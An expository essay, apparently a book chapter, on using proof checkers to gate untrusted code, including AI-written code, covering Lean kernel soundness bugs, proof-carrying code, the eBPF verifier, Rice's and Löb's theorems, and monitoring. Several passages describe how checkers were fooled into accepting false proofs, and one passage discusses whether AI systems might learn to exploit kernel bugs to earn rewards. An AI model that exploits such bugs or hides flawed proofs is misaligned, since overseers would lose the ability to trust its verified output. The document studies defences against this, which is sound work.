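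For statements about whole numbers in general, the size of a statement puts no limit on the size of its shortest proof, as Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) point out in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. More exactly, no program can calculate such a limit from the statement's size. If one could, another program could settle any statement by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle them all.

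A checker that requires proofs will reject some correct programs because nobody can supply a proof of manageable length. This may be uncommon in practice, since programmers usually have a reason to expect their code to work, and a proof is often that reason written out in full. But a useful program could still, in theory, work for no reason anyone can state briefly, and a large neural network might be one.

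### The objection that nobody reads these proofs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the most famous attack on program verification, accepted that formal proofs were possible in principle but denied that they would convince anyone. It argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own words, generalised it and used it elsewhere without running into trouble. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

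They also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The impasse lasted until a third group obtained the American result by a different method.

They argued that proofs about programs get none of this attention because the proofs are long, shallow and dull. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote of a typical one. Without readers, such a proof could not gain credibility gradually, as a theorem does, so people would have to accept it on blind faith or not at all.

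Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a vote cannot decide which. In a later comment on that reply, *Letter to the Editor*, he granted that the paper made some excellent observations but thought it contrasted a sensible engineering approach with only the most naive form of verification. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Nobody reads a compiler's output either, yet people came to trust compilers.

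These replies are persuasive about individual steps, but readers check steps badly when there are many. A proof checker could have resolved the topologists' stalemate if anyone had been able to write both proofs out formally. Asperti and colleagues give the later example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees spent three years on the proof and believed it, but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then set out to have a computer check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts the conjecture among the theorems with a complete formal proof.

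De Millo and colleagues' second argument has held up better. A program's requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step to a formal specification must also be informal, and no proof can cover it. Maurer agreed that a proof of correctness needs both a formal part and an informal one. The informal part can be large. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A machine can confirm that a payroll program follows a specification of those rates, but people have to decide whether the specification is right.

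A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, Paulson notes, because the steps do not go the way a reader expects. If nobody reads the proof, the mistake can go unnoticed, because a checker tests only whether the proof is valid and will accept a valid proof about the wrong thing.

In a more recent version of the objection, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for Proofs and Prompts, that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. That is a fair description of how most people use a proof checker. Unlike with ordinary authority, however, a doubter can run another checker or write a new one, and the answer does not depend on anyone's reputation.

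### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Line 4 of the refutation follows from lines 1 and 2 whether it came from a mathematician, a faulty solver or a lucky guess. A false step meant to deceive the checker fails the same test as an honest mistake. A proof checker can therefore control software from a source that nobody trusts.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof without relying on Alpöge's reputation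 or Claude's reliability. It did so on the grounds that the statement was the right one, the code compiled, the code proved that statement, and the proof was valid.

Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The community could therefore focus on checking a short statement and leave the 17 million lines to machines.

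Who runs the checker still matters. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that had helped find the proof. If that had been the only check, everyone would have had to trust the tool's report. But dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained an identical proof file, and checkers written by several developers accepted it.

A proof author's motives also matter if the author can influence anything besides the proof. Paulson imagines a contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system and hides gaps in the verification, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. In 2022 he thought that guarding against this seemed paranoid, but it is reasonable in meta-control, where the author may be a stranger or an AI system that nobody fully understands. The pump should keep its own checker and its own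 copy of the dose specification, and accept only the program and the proof from the sender.

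## Errors in the proof checker itself

If a bug makes the pump's checker reject a valid proof, the pump keeps its old software until the manufacturer rewrites the proof. A bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof is much worse, because anyone who knows about the bug can use it to prove anything.

### Why one false proof is enough

Suppose a bug lets someone prove that 0 = 1. The rest takes only school algebra, with d standing for any dose:

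```
0 = 1              accepted because of the bug
0 * d = 1 * d      multiply both sides by d
0 = d              simplify
0 <= maximum       from the precondition
d <= maximum       put d in place of 0
```

Every line after the first is a valid step. Every routine now has a proof that it never exceeds the maximum, even one that multiplies each request by a thousand.

Proof assistants contain a statement called False, which should have no proof, and a rule that any statement follows from it. Proofs use this rule to dismiss impossible cases, and it does no harm in a sound system. But a proof of False would make every statement provable, so people who find a soundness error usually demonstrate it by proving False.

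An error in the checker's kernel doesn't make existing theorems wrong. A proof that never touched the faulty code is as valid as before, and its owner can confirm this by rechecking it with the repaired kernel. Honest users can work with a flawed kernel for years without triggering the flaw by accident. This offers little reassurance in meta-control, where the author of a proof may be looking for the flaw.

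Paulson notes that people have found soundness errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that several in Rocq came from the code for pattern matching in recursive functions. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq with expert help. It found none in Lean's official kernel, which was encouraging but weak evidence that the kernel was sound. Four months later, people using newer models found errors there too.

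### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The first was fairly harmless. Patrick Hulin found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the error only with a program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways.

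The next error got much more attention. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

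Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

The error was in the code for new data types. A Lean user can define a tree, for example, as a label together with a list of smaller trees. Because this definition refers to lists of trees, the kernel first translates it into a simpler form. For some unusual definitions, the translation dropped part of the user's text before the kernel had checked it. Something meaningless in that part could lead to a proof of False. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

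Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the error, because the front end, which turns source text into definitions for the kernel, catches the bad part. But Lean also lets users write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls proposals to restrict metaprograms misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions whatever the software around it does.

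Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated gap, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof passed a version of nanoda from before that fix. The proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the spot that the official kernel never inspected.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both errors were found around the same time because models capable of finding them had just become available.

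Kumar also had a company to promote, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker he co-wrote. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a bet discussed at the end of this section, describes the disproof as part of the company's launch. Anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat.

### Do independent checkers help?

Two days after the fix, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Nanoda had just failed too. He compared stored proofs, which take up a lot of memory, to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown and then finding that it doesn't start either.

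De Moura replied that the disproof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs, so a second checker does make cheating harder, provided that both are up to date. As new evidence, he cited further mistakes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found in the official kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The mistakes took six fixes to correct, and Nanoda caught all of them.

That answers Paulson's factual claim, although these errors were found by someone looking for them, and no one had been relying on the false proofs. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, about the search for kernel bugs. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models.

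One error concerned how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test never declares different things equal, but it can miss an equality. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, which put A and C together. Its result for A and C therefore depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this inconsistency, and nanoda caught both. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has tested directly. On 3 December, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, reported that the latest test build of Lean appears to have an equality test that does not miss equalities in this way.

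The second route came from a question the kernel sometimes could not answer, namely whether an expression was a proposition. It treated "can't tell" as "no" when it should have rejected the input, and so skipped a safeguard. This time nanoda accepted the false proof as well. (The third route was an overflowing counter in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath the kernel, and did not affect checkers built without that code.)

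A second checker caught most but not all of the errors, much as Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs would suggest. Copying code from one checker to another makes shared errors more likely. Lean4lean, a third checker, shared the Collatz error because its author had ported that part from the official kernel. A pump would also need a secure way to update its checker. Otherwise, it might run the equivalent of the old nanoda for ten years.

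Paulson's other complaint, about the size of the kernel, has held up better. Systems such as HOL Light assume only a few basic principles. If users want lists, trees or recursive functions, the system constructs them from those principles and proves that they behave as they should. A mistake in the construction can make a proof fail, but it cannot produce a contradiction, because the small kernel still checks every step. Lean and Rocq have rules for such things in the kernel, and that is where the errors were. Paulson repeats Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil, though he admits that the toil is like breaking rocks. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

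Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position. In August, Breitner released a tool, lean-inductive-models, that rebuilds Lean's data types from five basic ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. The tool also caught both exploits based on equality.

### Kernels that come with a proof

Breitner describes the development of that tool in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He began on 30 July by asking Claude for a checker that would justify every step in a simpler logic based on sets. Such a checker produces a certificate for each proof it accepts, so nobody needs to trust the checker as a whole. Breitner's checker could eventually handle a large part of Mathlib, but he gave it up because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

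The alternative is to prove once, in advance, that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean now has a checker, con-leche, with such a proof. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof interprets every Lean expression as a set. A statement becomes a set, a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set, and False becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they all fit this interpretation. It therefore cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set. The argument covers both the code and Lean's logic, which some people had doubts about.

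No consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the proof has to rely on an outside assumption that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians would worry about. A bigger concern is that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, even though errors in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. This would matter only if the proof depended on a remaining error in the official kernel. Anyone can check for that by running the proof through other kernels, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because different kernels have had the same errors.

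The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the compiled program that runs, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept something false. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, depends on Aeneas and the Rust compiler instead of Lean's compiler. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug, so he recommends checking a proof with both programs. However, both rely on the same consistency proof, so a mistake in it would affect both.

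Con-leche is fast, which is a little surprising for a verified program. On all of Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Lean community used con-leche as one of its checks on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November. By then, Lean users could choose from 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, though most of them were unverified.

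None of this verifies the official kernel, which is a separate program in C++. Lean4lean follows that kernel much more closely, so a proof about lean4lean would be better evidence about the kernel. Mario Carneiro has worked on such a proof for years and has already found one soundness error in the process. The part on data types was still missing in July, and de Moura believes that finishing it would have exposed the Collatz error. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI system had completed the theory, but nobody had published it.

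Size is now the main difficulty. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and Anthropic had to recheck the 29,511 theorems that the final result depends on. One project on a theorem in information theory has passed 50 million lines, and some people propose libraries of over a billion.

If checking time grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would need about half an hour for 50 million lines and 11 hours for a billion. Those times would be tolerable for checking a finished proof once, but users currently have to export the entire development as text and recheck all of it after every change. De Moura writes that this approach does not scale, and that external checkers need a compact binary format and a way to check only what has changed.

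### Checking a proof whose author may cheat

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, gives different advice for honest and malicious proof authors. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, while a malicious one tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The section classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious because of how much checking they need, which doesn't imply that AI systems usually cheat.

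The check marks that the editor displays beside a theorem are enough for everyday work, but they are easy to fake. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed them next to a nonsensical proof that exploited a bug in Lean's handling of text, outside the kernel.

The next step is an axiom audit. A Lean user can add any statement as an axiom, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will continue checking. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any gap left with `sorry`. This catches an unfinished proof, or an assumption buried 10,000 lines deep. It would not have caught the Collatz disproof, which contained no `sorry`. A metaprogram can also interfere with the command, because both run inside the same copy of Lean.

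A replay avoids much of this interference. A separate program runs the finished definitions and proofs through the kernel again, in a fresh process where the author's metaprograms are not running. The replay will find anything the author added that the kernel had not accepted.

For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement to be proved. Comparator processes the author's code in a sandbox, which is meant to stop it from affecting the rest of the computer, and extracts only a list of definitions and proofs in a format that cannot run as a program. It then confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement and sends the proof to the kernel and to external checkers. No kernel can check whether the trusted statement says what the user meant.

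Comparator isolates the author's code but relies on the kernels it calls. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged that comparator did not catch the Collatz error, and urged users to update nanoda too. Since October, users have been able to run `lake check --paranoid` to recheck a project in a sandbox with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a copy of the official kernel built to stop if something corrupts its memory.

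Well before these events, Jason Rute (2025) wrote in a discussion among Lean users that such a tool may wrongly reject a few unusual proofs but must never wrongly accept one. If it did, the developers should treat the failure as seriously as a kernel bug, even if the fault lay outside the kernel. The same standard suits the pump, which can run its old software for another week if the tool rejects a valid proof.

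Users do not always run these checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated code requires.

### Have AI systems tried to cheat a kernel?

An AI system rewarded for every proof the kernel accepts could, in principle, learn to look for kernel bugs instead of valid proofs. Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He has seen "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky, but he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

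He is well placed to know about public cases, but he would not see what happens inside a company's training runs. The LessWrong post on the bet raises this doubt about the errors that OpenAI reported, because it was unclear whether OpenAI had found them all deliberately or a model had stumbled on some while trying to earn a reward.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experts within a year of their September 2026 post. To count, the proof must pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and the flaw must stay hidden for at least 48 hours. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count. Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, expects this to happen because this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat.

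Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness errors and more cheating, but doubts that the cheating would stay hidden for long. An exploit that gets past the kernel still has to look normal in every other respect. In the Collatz case, anyone who wrote the faulty definition as ordinary source code would have got an error immediately. Experts can also study the exported proof safely because it contains no executable code. Thomas worries most about volume. People can examine a short proof thoroughly, but a model can produce 100 million lines, and the exploit may take up only a few of them.

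## Requiring a proof before a program may run

A dishonest manufacturer could send the pump new dosing software that has no dose limit, along with a valid proof about the old dose limiter. The pump must therefore check that the proof applies to the program it will run. Proof-carrying code does this by having the machine that will run the program determine for itself what the proof must show.

### Proof-carrying code

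Necula and Lee proposed the method for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula described it more generally in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Some applications run much faster if they can put their own code into the operating system's kernel, its privileged core (which is different from the kernel of a proof assistant). A mistake there can crash the whole machine, so the system needs a way to check that the code is safe, whoever wrote it.

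The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that turns machine code into a proof obligation, a set of rules that proofs may use, and a precondition that states what the kernel guarantees whenever it starts the code. The producer runs the procedure on a program, proves the resulting obligation, and sends the kernel the code and the proof. The kernel recomputes the obligation from the code it received and runs the code only after checking that the proof proves exactly that obligation.

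In Necula and Lee's first example, the kernel keeps a tag and a data word for each user. A user's code may read both words, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Their sample program adds one to the data when the tag permits it. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, like the weakest-precondition rules, and adds a condition for every access to memory. Simplified, the obligation is:

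```
readable(tag)  and  readable(data)
and  (tag is not 0  implies  writable(data))        the precondition

implies

readable(data)  and  readable(tag)
and  (tag is not 0  implies  writable(data))        what the code needs
```

The proof is almost immediate. It needs one arithmetic rule because the program finds the tag's address by adding 8 and then subtracting 8, which gives back the original number only if it fits in a 64-bit word. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the proof would have to establish `writable(data)` in every case, which the precondition does not imply.

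Altering the code on its way to the kernel usually changes what must be proved, so the proof fails the check. If the altered code still passes, it also obeys the policy. A digital signature shows only who sent the code, which may still be unsafe.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that the filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175-MHz computer.

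| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. The checker was about five pages of C.

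After accepting a filter, the kernel could run it without further checks. The standard method at the time interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, which was about ten times slower. The filters with proofs were also about 25% faster than filters with run-time checks built into their machine code, and faster than versions written in Modula-3, a language designed to prevent memory errors. For the TCP filter, the time saved in running it exceeded the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the built-in checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so both points were reached in under half a minute.

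These were tiny programs without loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop. The kernel could check its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered the difficulty of producing proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wider use, and warned that a long chain of branches could make a proof exponentially large. A producer who cannot find a proof can instead add a run-time check to the program, which makes the program a little slower and the proof much easier.

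### Checking one result at a time

The proof about a packet filter covers every packet the filter will receive. Two related methods instead check a single result and need no proof about the program that produced it.

Translation validation applies this requirement to compilers. Engineers may have proved the pump's source code correct, but the pump runs machine code, and a compiler bug could make the two differ. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed that a tool should compare the input and output of each run of a compiler. For example, a compiler may halve a number by shifting its bits one place to the right, which is faster than dividing. For −3, division in C gives −1 but the shift gives −2. A validator can use an SMT solver to search for a number on which the two versions disagree, such as −3. If the program ensures that the number is never negative, the validator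 adds this as an assumption and the solver finds no disagreement. Other compiler bugs matter to the pump only if they affect its own code. Alive2, a validator for the widely used LLVM compiler system, uses an SMT solver in this way, though it follows loops for only a limited number of passes.

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer. Suppose a patient needs several drugs through two intravenous lines, and some pairs of drugs must not share a line. This can be drawn as a graph in which each drug is a point and incompatible drugs are connected. The drugs fit on two lines exactly when the graph is two-colourable, meaning that each point can be given one of two colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. If such a colouring exists, it is the certificate.

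If no two-colouring exists, the algorithm can return an odd cycle, such as five drugs A, B, C, D and E in which each is incompatible with the next and E is incompatible with A. Colours must alternate around the cycle, so A, C and E must have the same colour, but E and A need different colours because they are incompatible. The checker only has to find the five pairs on the list of incompatible drugs and confirm that five is odd. Every graph that is not two-colourable contains an odd cycle, so both answers always have a short certificate. Certificates for other problems can be much longer, such as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

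### The Linux eBPF verifier

The most widely used gate of this kind is the eBPF verifier, a part of the Linux kernel that checks programs without requiring users to supply a proof. eBPF, a descendant of the interpreted packet filters in Necula and Lee's comparison, lets users load small programs into the kernel. Companies use it in large computing clusters for networking, monitoring and security. When someone loads a program, the verifier analyses it and rejects it unless the analysis establishes that the program uses memory safely and terminates.

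The verifier uses abstract interpretation. It follows the paths through the program and records, for each register, several ranges of possible values and which bits have known values (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026, *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*). Like the simple analyser that gave a false alarm about the repaired binary search, it does not record how one register relates to another.

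*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer and then up to 800 − n more after them, so it can never write past the end. The verifier records that the second write starts between 0 and 800 and has a length between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the write could reach byte 1,600.

False rejections can do serious damage. Suppose a register must contain 15, and the program has a branch for values up to 10. The program can never take that branch, but an older version of the verifier gave the register a range "from 15 to 10", continued its analysis, and later reset the range to include every value. It could then reject the program because of code that would never run. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that errors of this type persisted for over three years. In one incident, a server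 restarted, its kernel rejected valid programs from the networking system Cilium, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. The researchers have developed a check that detects such impossible branches, and Linux has adopted its central component. A pump that failed to start for a similar reason could harm the patient.

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. *SafeBPF* (2024) counts 41 recorded vulnerabilities, 28 of them concerning memory safety. One, from 2021, came from a mistake in tracking the ranges of 32-bit numbers. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found further bugs, including two that a local user could exploit to gain higher privileges. Most Linux distributions now prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default. This is sensible, but under that default the verifier no longer checks programs from the untrusted users it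 was built to guard against.

Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier correct. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues found that some operations gave wrong ranges, which a later step happened to correct (*Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel*, 2024). The proofs about arithmetic and branches now extend to a 2026 version of Linux. They did not reveal the "15 to 10" problem because they covered only branches that a program can take. As of 2024, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, nobody had comprehensively verified the verifier, which is large and changes with every release.

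### Adding proofs to eBPF

Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed using proofs for cases that the verifier cannot resolve on its own. In such a case, the kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the safety check fails. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that this is impossible, and the kernel checks the proof. With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, and the solver, which does not need to be trusted, has more than 500,000.

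Cai and colleagues found at least 13 bugs in those 5,000 lines while trying to formalise the checker. It accepted some steps without examining them. One of its multiplication rules holds for ordinary whole numbers but fails when a product wraps around, as when 64 × 2 becomes −128 in 8 bits. They used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that the operating system's checker accepted as a refutation of any formula, an instance of the "0 = 1" problem.

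Keel replaced the old checker and has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. The proof covers the C code as well as the algorithm. It also shows that the checker's time and memory grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so an attacker cannot stall the kernel with a malicious certificate. On 1,588 program files from real projects and other sources, Keel gave the same verdicts as the old checker and ran 1.3 times as fast. People still have to trust the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula.

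*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype closer to the 1996 design. The producer supplies the loop invariants and other facts, and the kernel only checks them. The prototype so far handles a subset of eBPF programs. Fink identifies the safety policy as a central problem because it must cover every kernel function a program might call and change whenever those functions change.

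### Rice's theorem and what a gate can do anyway

No check can accept every safe program and refuse every unsafe one. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which covers properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

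To see why, suppose that `safe(p)` always finishes and always returns the right answer about whether program p will stay within the maximum dose. Then someone could write this:

```
tricky:
    if safe(tricky):  deliver(maximum + 1)
    else:             deliver(0)
```

If `safe` returns "yes", the program delivers an overdose, and if it returns "no", the program is harmless. Both answers are wrong, so `safe` cannot exist. (A program can obtain its own text by a standard method.) The same argument works for any other behavioural property, with the two deliveries replaced by a program that has the property and one that lacks it. Strictly, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real pump has a finite number of states, but far too many to check them all.

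A gate only has to be right about the programs it accepts. Sun and Su's slides, *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, distinguish a sound verifier, which never proves a property that does not hold, from a complete one, which proves every property that does. Rice's theorem rules out having both, so the designer of a gate gives up completeness.

`tricky` shows the drawback of that. If a sound gate replaces `safe`, it must reject `tricky`, because `tricky` would deliver an overdose if accepted. Once rejected, `tricky` delivers nothing, so the gate has rejected a safe program, although nobody wanted this particular one.

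The theorem does not determine how many useful programs a gate will reject. Sun's 512 programs suggest that the number depends greatly on the method, since most of them needed only a better argument. Producers can also make a program provably safe by passing its doses through the dose limiter, which changes nothing if the program would never have exceeded the maximum. The same approach works for any rule that a run-time check can enforce. The limiter cannot guarantee that the patient will eventually receive enough of the drug, because it does not raise doses that are too low.

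### A limit based on Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) argues for a stricter limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a million zeros have low complexity and a million random digits almost certainly have very high complexity. Hasan considers records that contain an AI system's input, its output and a policy, such as keeping a minimum stopping distance.

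Under the theorem, every fixed, sound proof system has a limit on n above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "this record complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the record. That program would be a description of the record much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

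Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity, n. This does not follow, because the theorem is about proving together that a record complies and that its complexity exceeds n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that even the complexity claim alone is unprovable when n is large, and a gate does not have to prove it. For example, a record might contain a million random sensor readings, a dose of 5 and a maximum of 10. Its complexity would be very high, but proving that 5 is at most 10 takes one step. Whenever a program can calculate whether a record complies, the calculation provides a proof, however complex the record is. Programs can normally check stopping distances in this way.

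Hasan recommends proof-carrying systems, in which each output arrives with its own proof, over fixed verifiers. But a proof-carrying system also has fixed proof rules, and if they allowed no proof for some output, nobody could attach one. The real advantage of proof-carrying code is that the producer has to find the proof.

### Can a system approve its own successor?

Requiring a proof imposes a limit when a proof system has to justify its own rules. Let T be a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that T cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, that if T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true", then T also proves S. T can therefore prove its own reliability about a statement only if it can prove that statement.

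The proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to its own provability. Every line below is a step within T:

```
L   means   "if L is provable, then S"

1   if L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then S"    meaning of L
2   if L is provable, so is "L is provable"               a proof can be checked
3   if L is provable, so is S                             from 1 and 2
4   if S is provable, then S                              the assumption
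5   if L is provable, then S                              from 3 and 4
6   L                                                     line 5 is L
7   S                                                     from 5, since line 6 proved L
```

Gödel's theorem follows if S is "0 = 1". A proof that T is consistent would show that "0 = 1" is unprovable, which would make line 4 vacuously true. Line 7 would then be a proof of "0 = 1".

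Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew out a consequence for AI systems that modify themselves in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose that program A acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It could replace itself with B, a faster program that follows the same rule. A cannot list everything B will do, so it needs a general argument:

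```
B takes only actions that T proves safe       true by design
any action that T proves safe is safe         T cannot prove this
so every action B takes is safe
```

If T proved the second line for every action, by Löb's theorem it would prove every action safe, including a lethal overdose. A must therefore reject B, even though B follows the same rule as A.

One answer is to give A a stronger system, consisting of T and an extra axiom that T's proofs are reliable. A can then approve a successor that uses T alone. But each successor must use a weaker system than the program that approves it, so a program that starts with ten such axioms runs out after ten generations. Another answer is to replace proof with probability. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually relies on the probabilities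 it will assign later. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

A fixed outside checker avoids the problem but does not solve it. People decide to trust T for reasons that cannot come from T itself, much as con-leche's consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The checker then applies T's rules to every program and never has to prove that the rules are sound. B may use any reasoning, provided that each action comes with a proof that the checker accepts. Alternatively, A can submit a proof about B's code, for example that every dose passes through the limiter. That proof is about doses, so it does not depend on whether B's reasoning is reliable.

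Even the checker can be replaced under this arrangement. The old checker can require a proof that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject, which is an ordinary statement about two programs. But it cannot approve a checker with stronger rules this way, so people have to make that decision.

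## Supervising an unproved controller while it runs

Many useful controllers will never pass a check that requires a proof. A large neural network comes with no loop invariants or explanation of why it works, and a human operator has no source code to verify. Engineers can still use such a controller safely if a monitor can take over in time and they can prove that the system stays safe afterward.

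### The Simplex design

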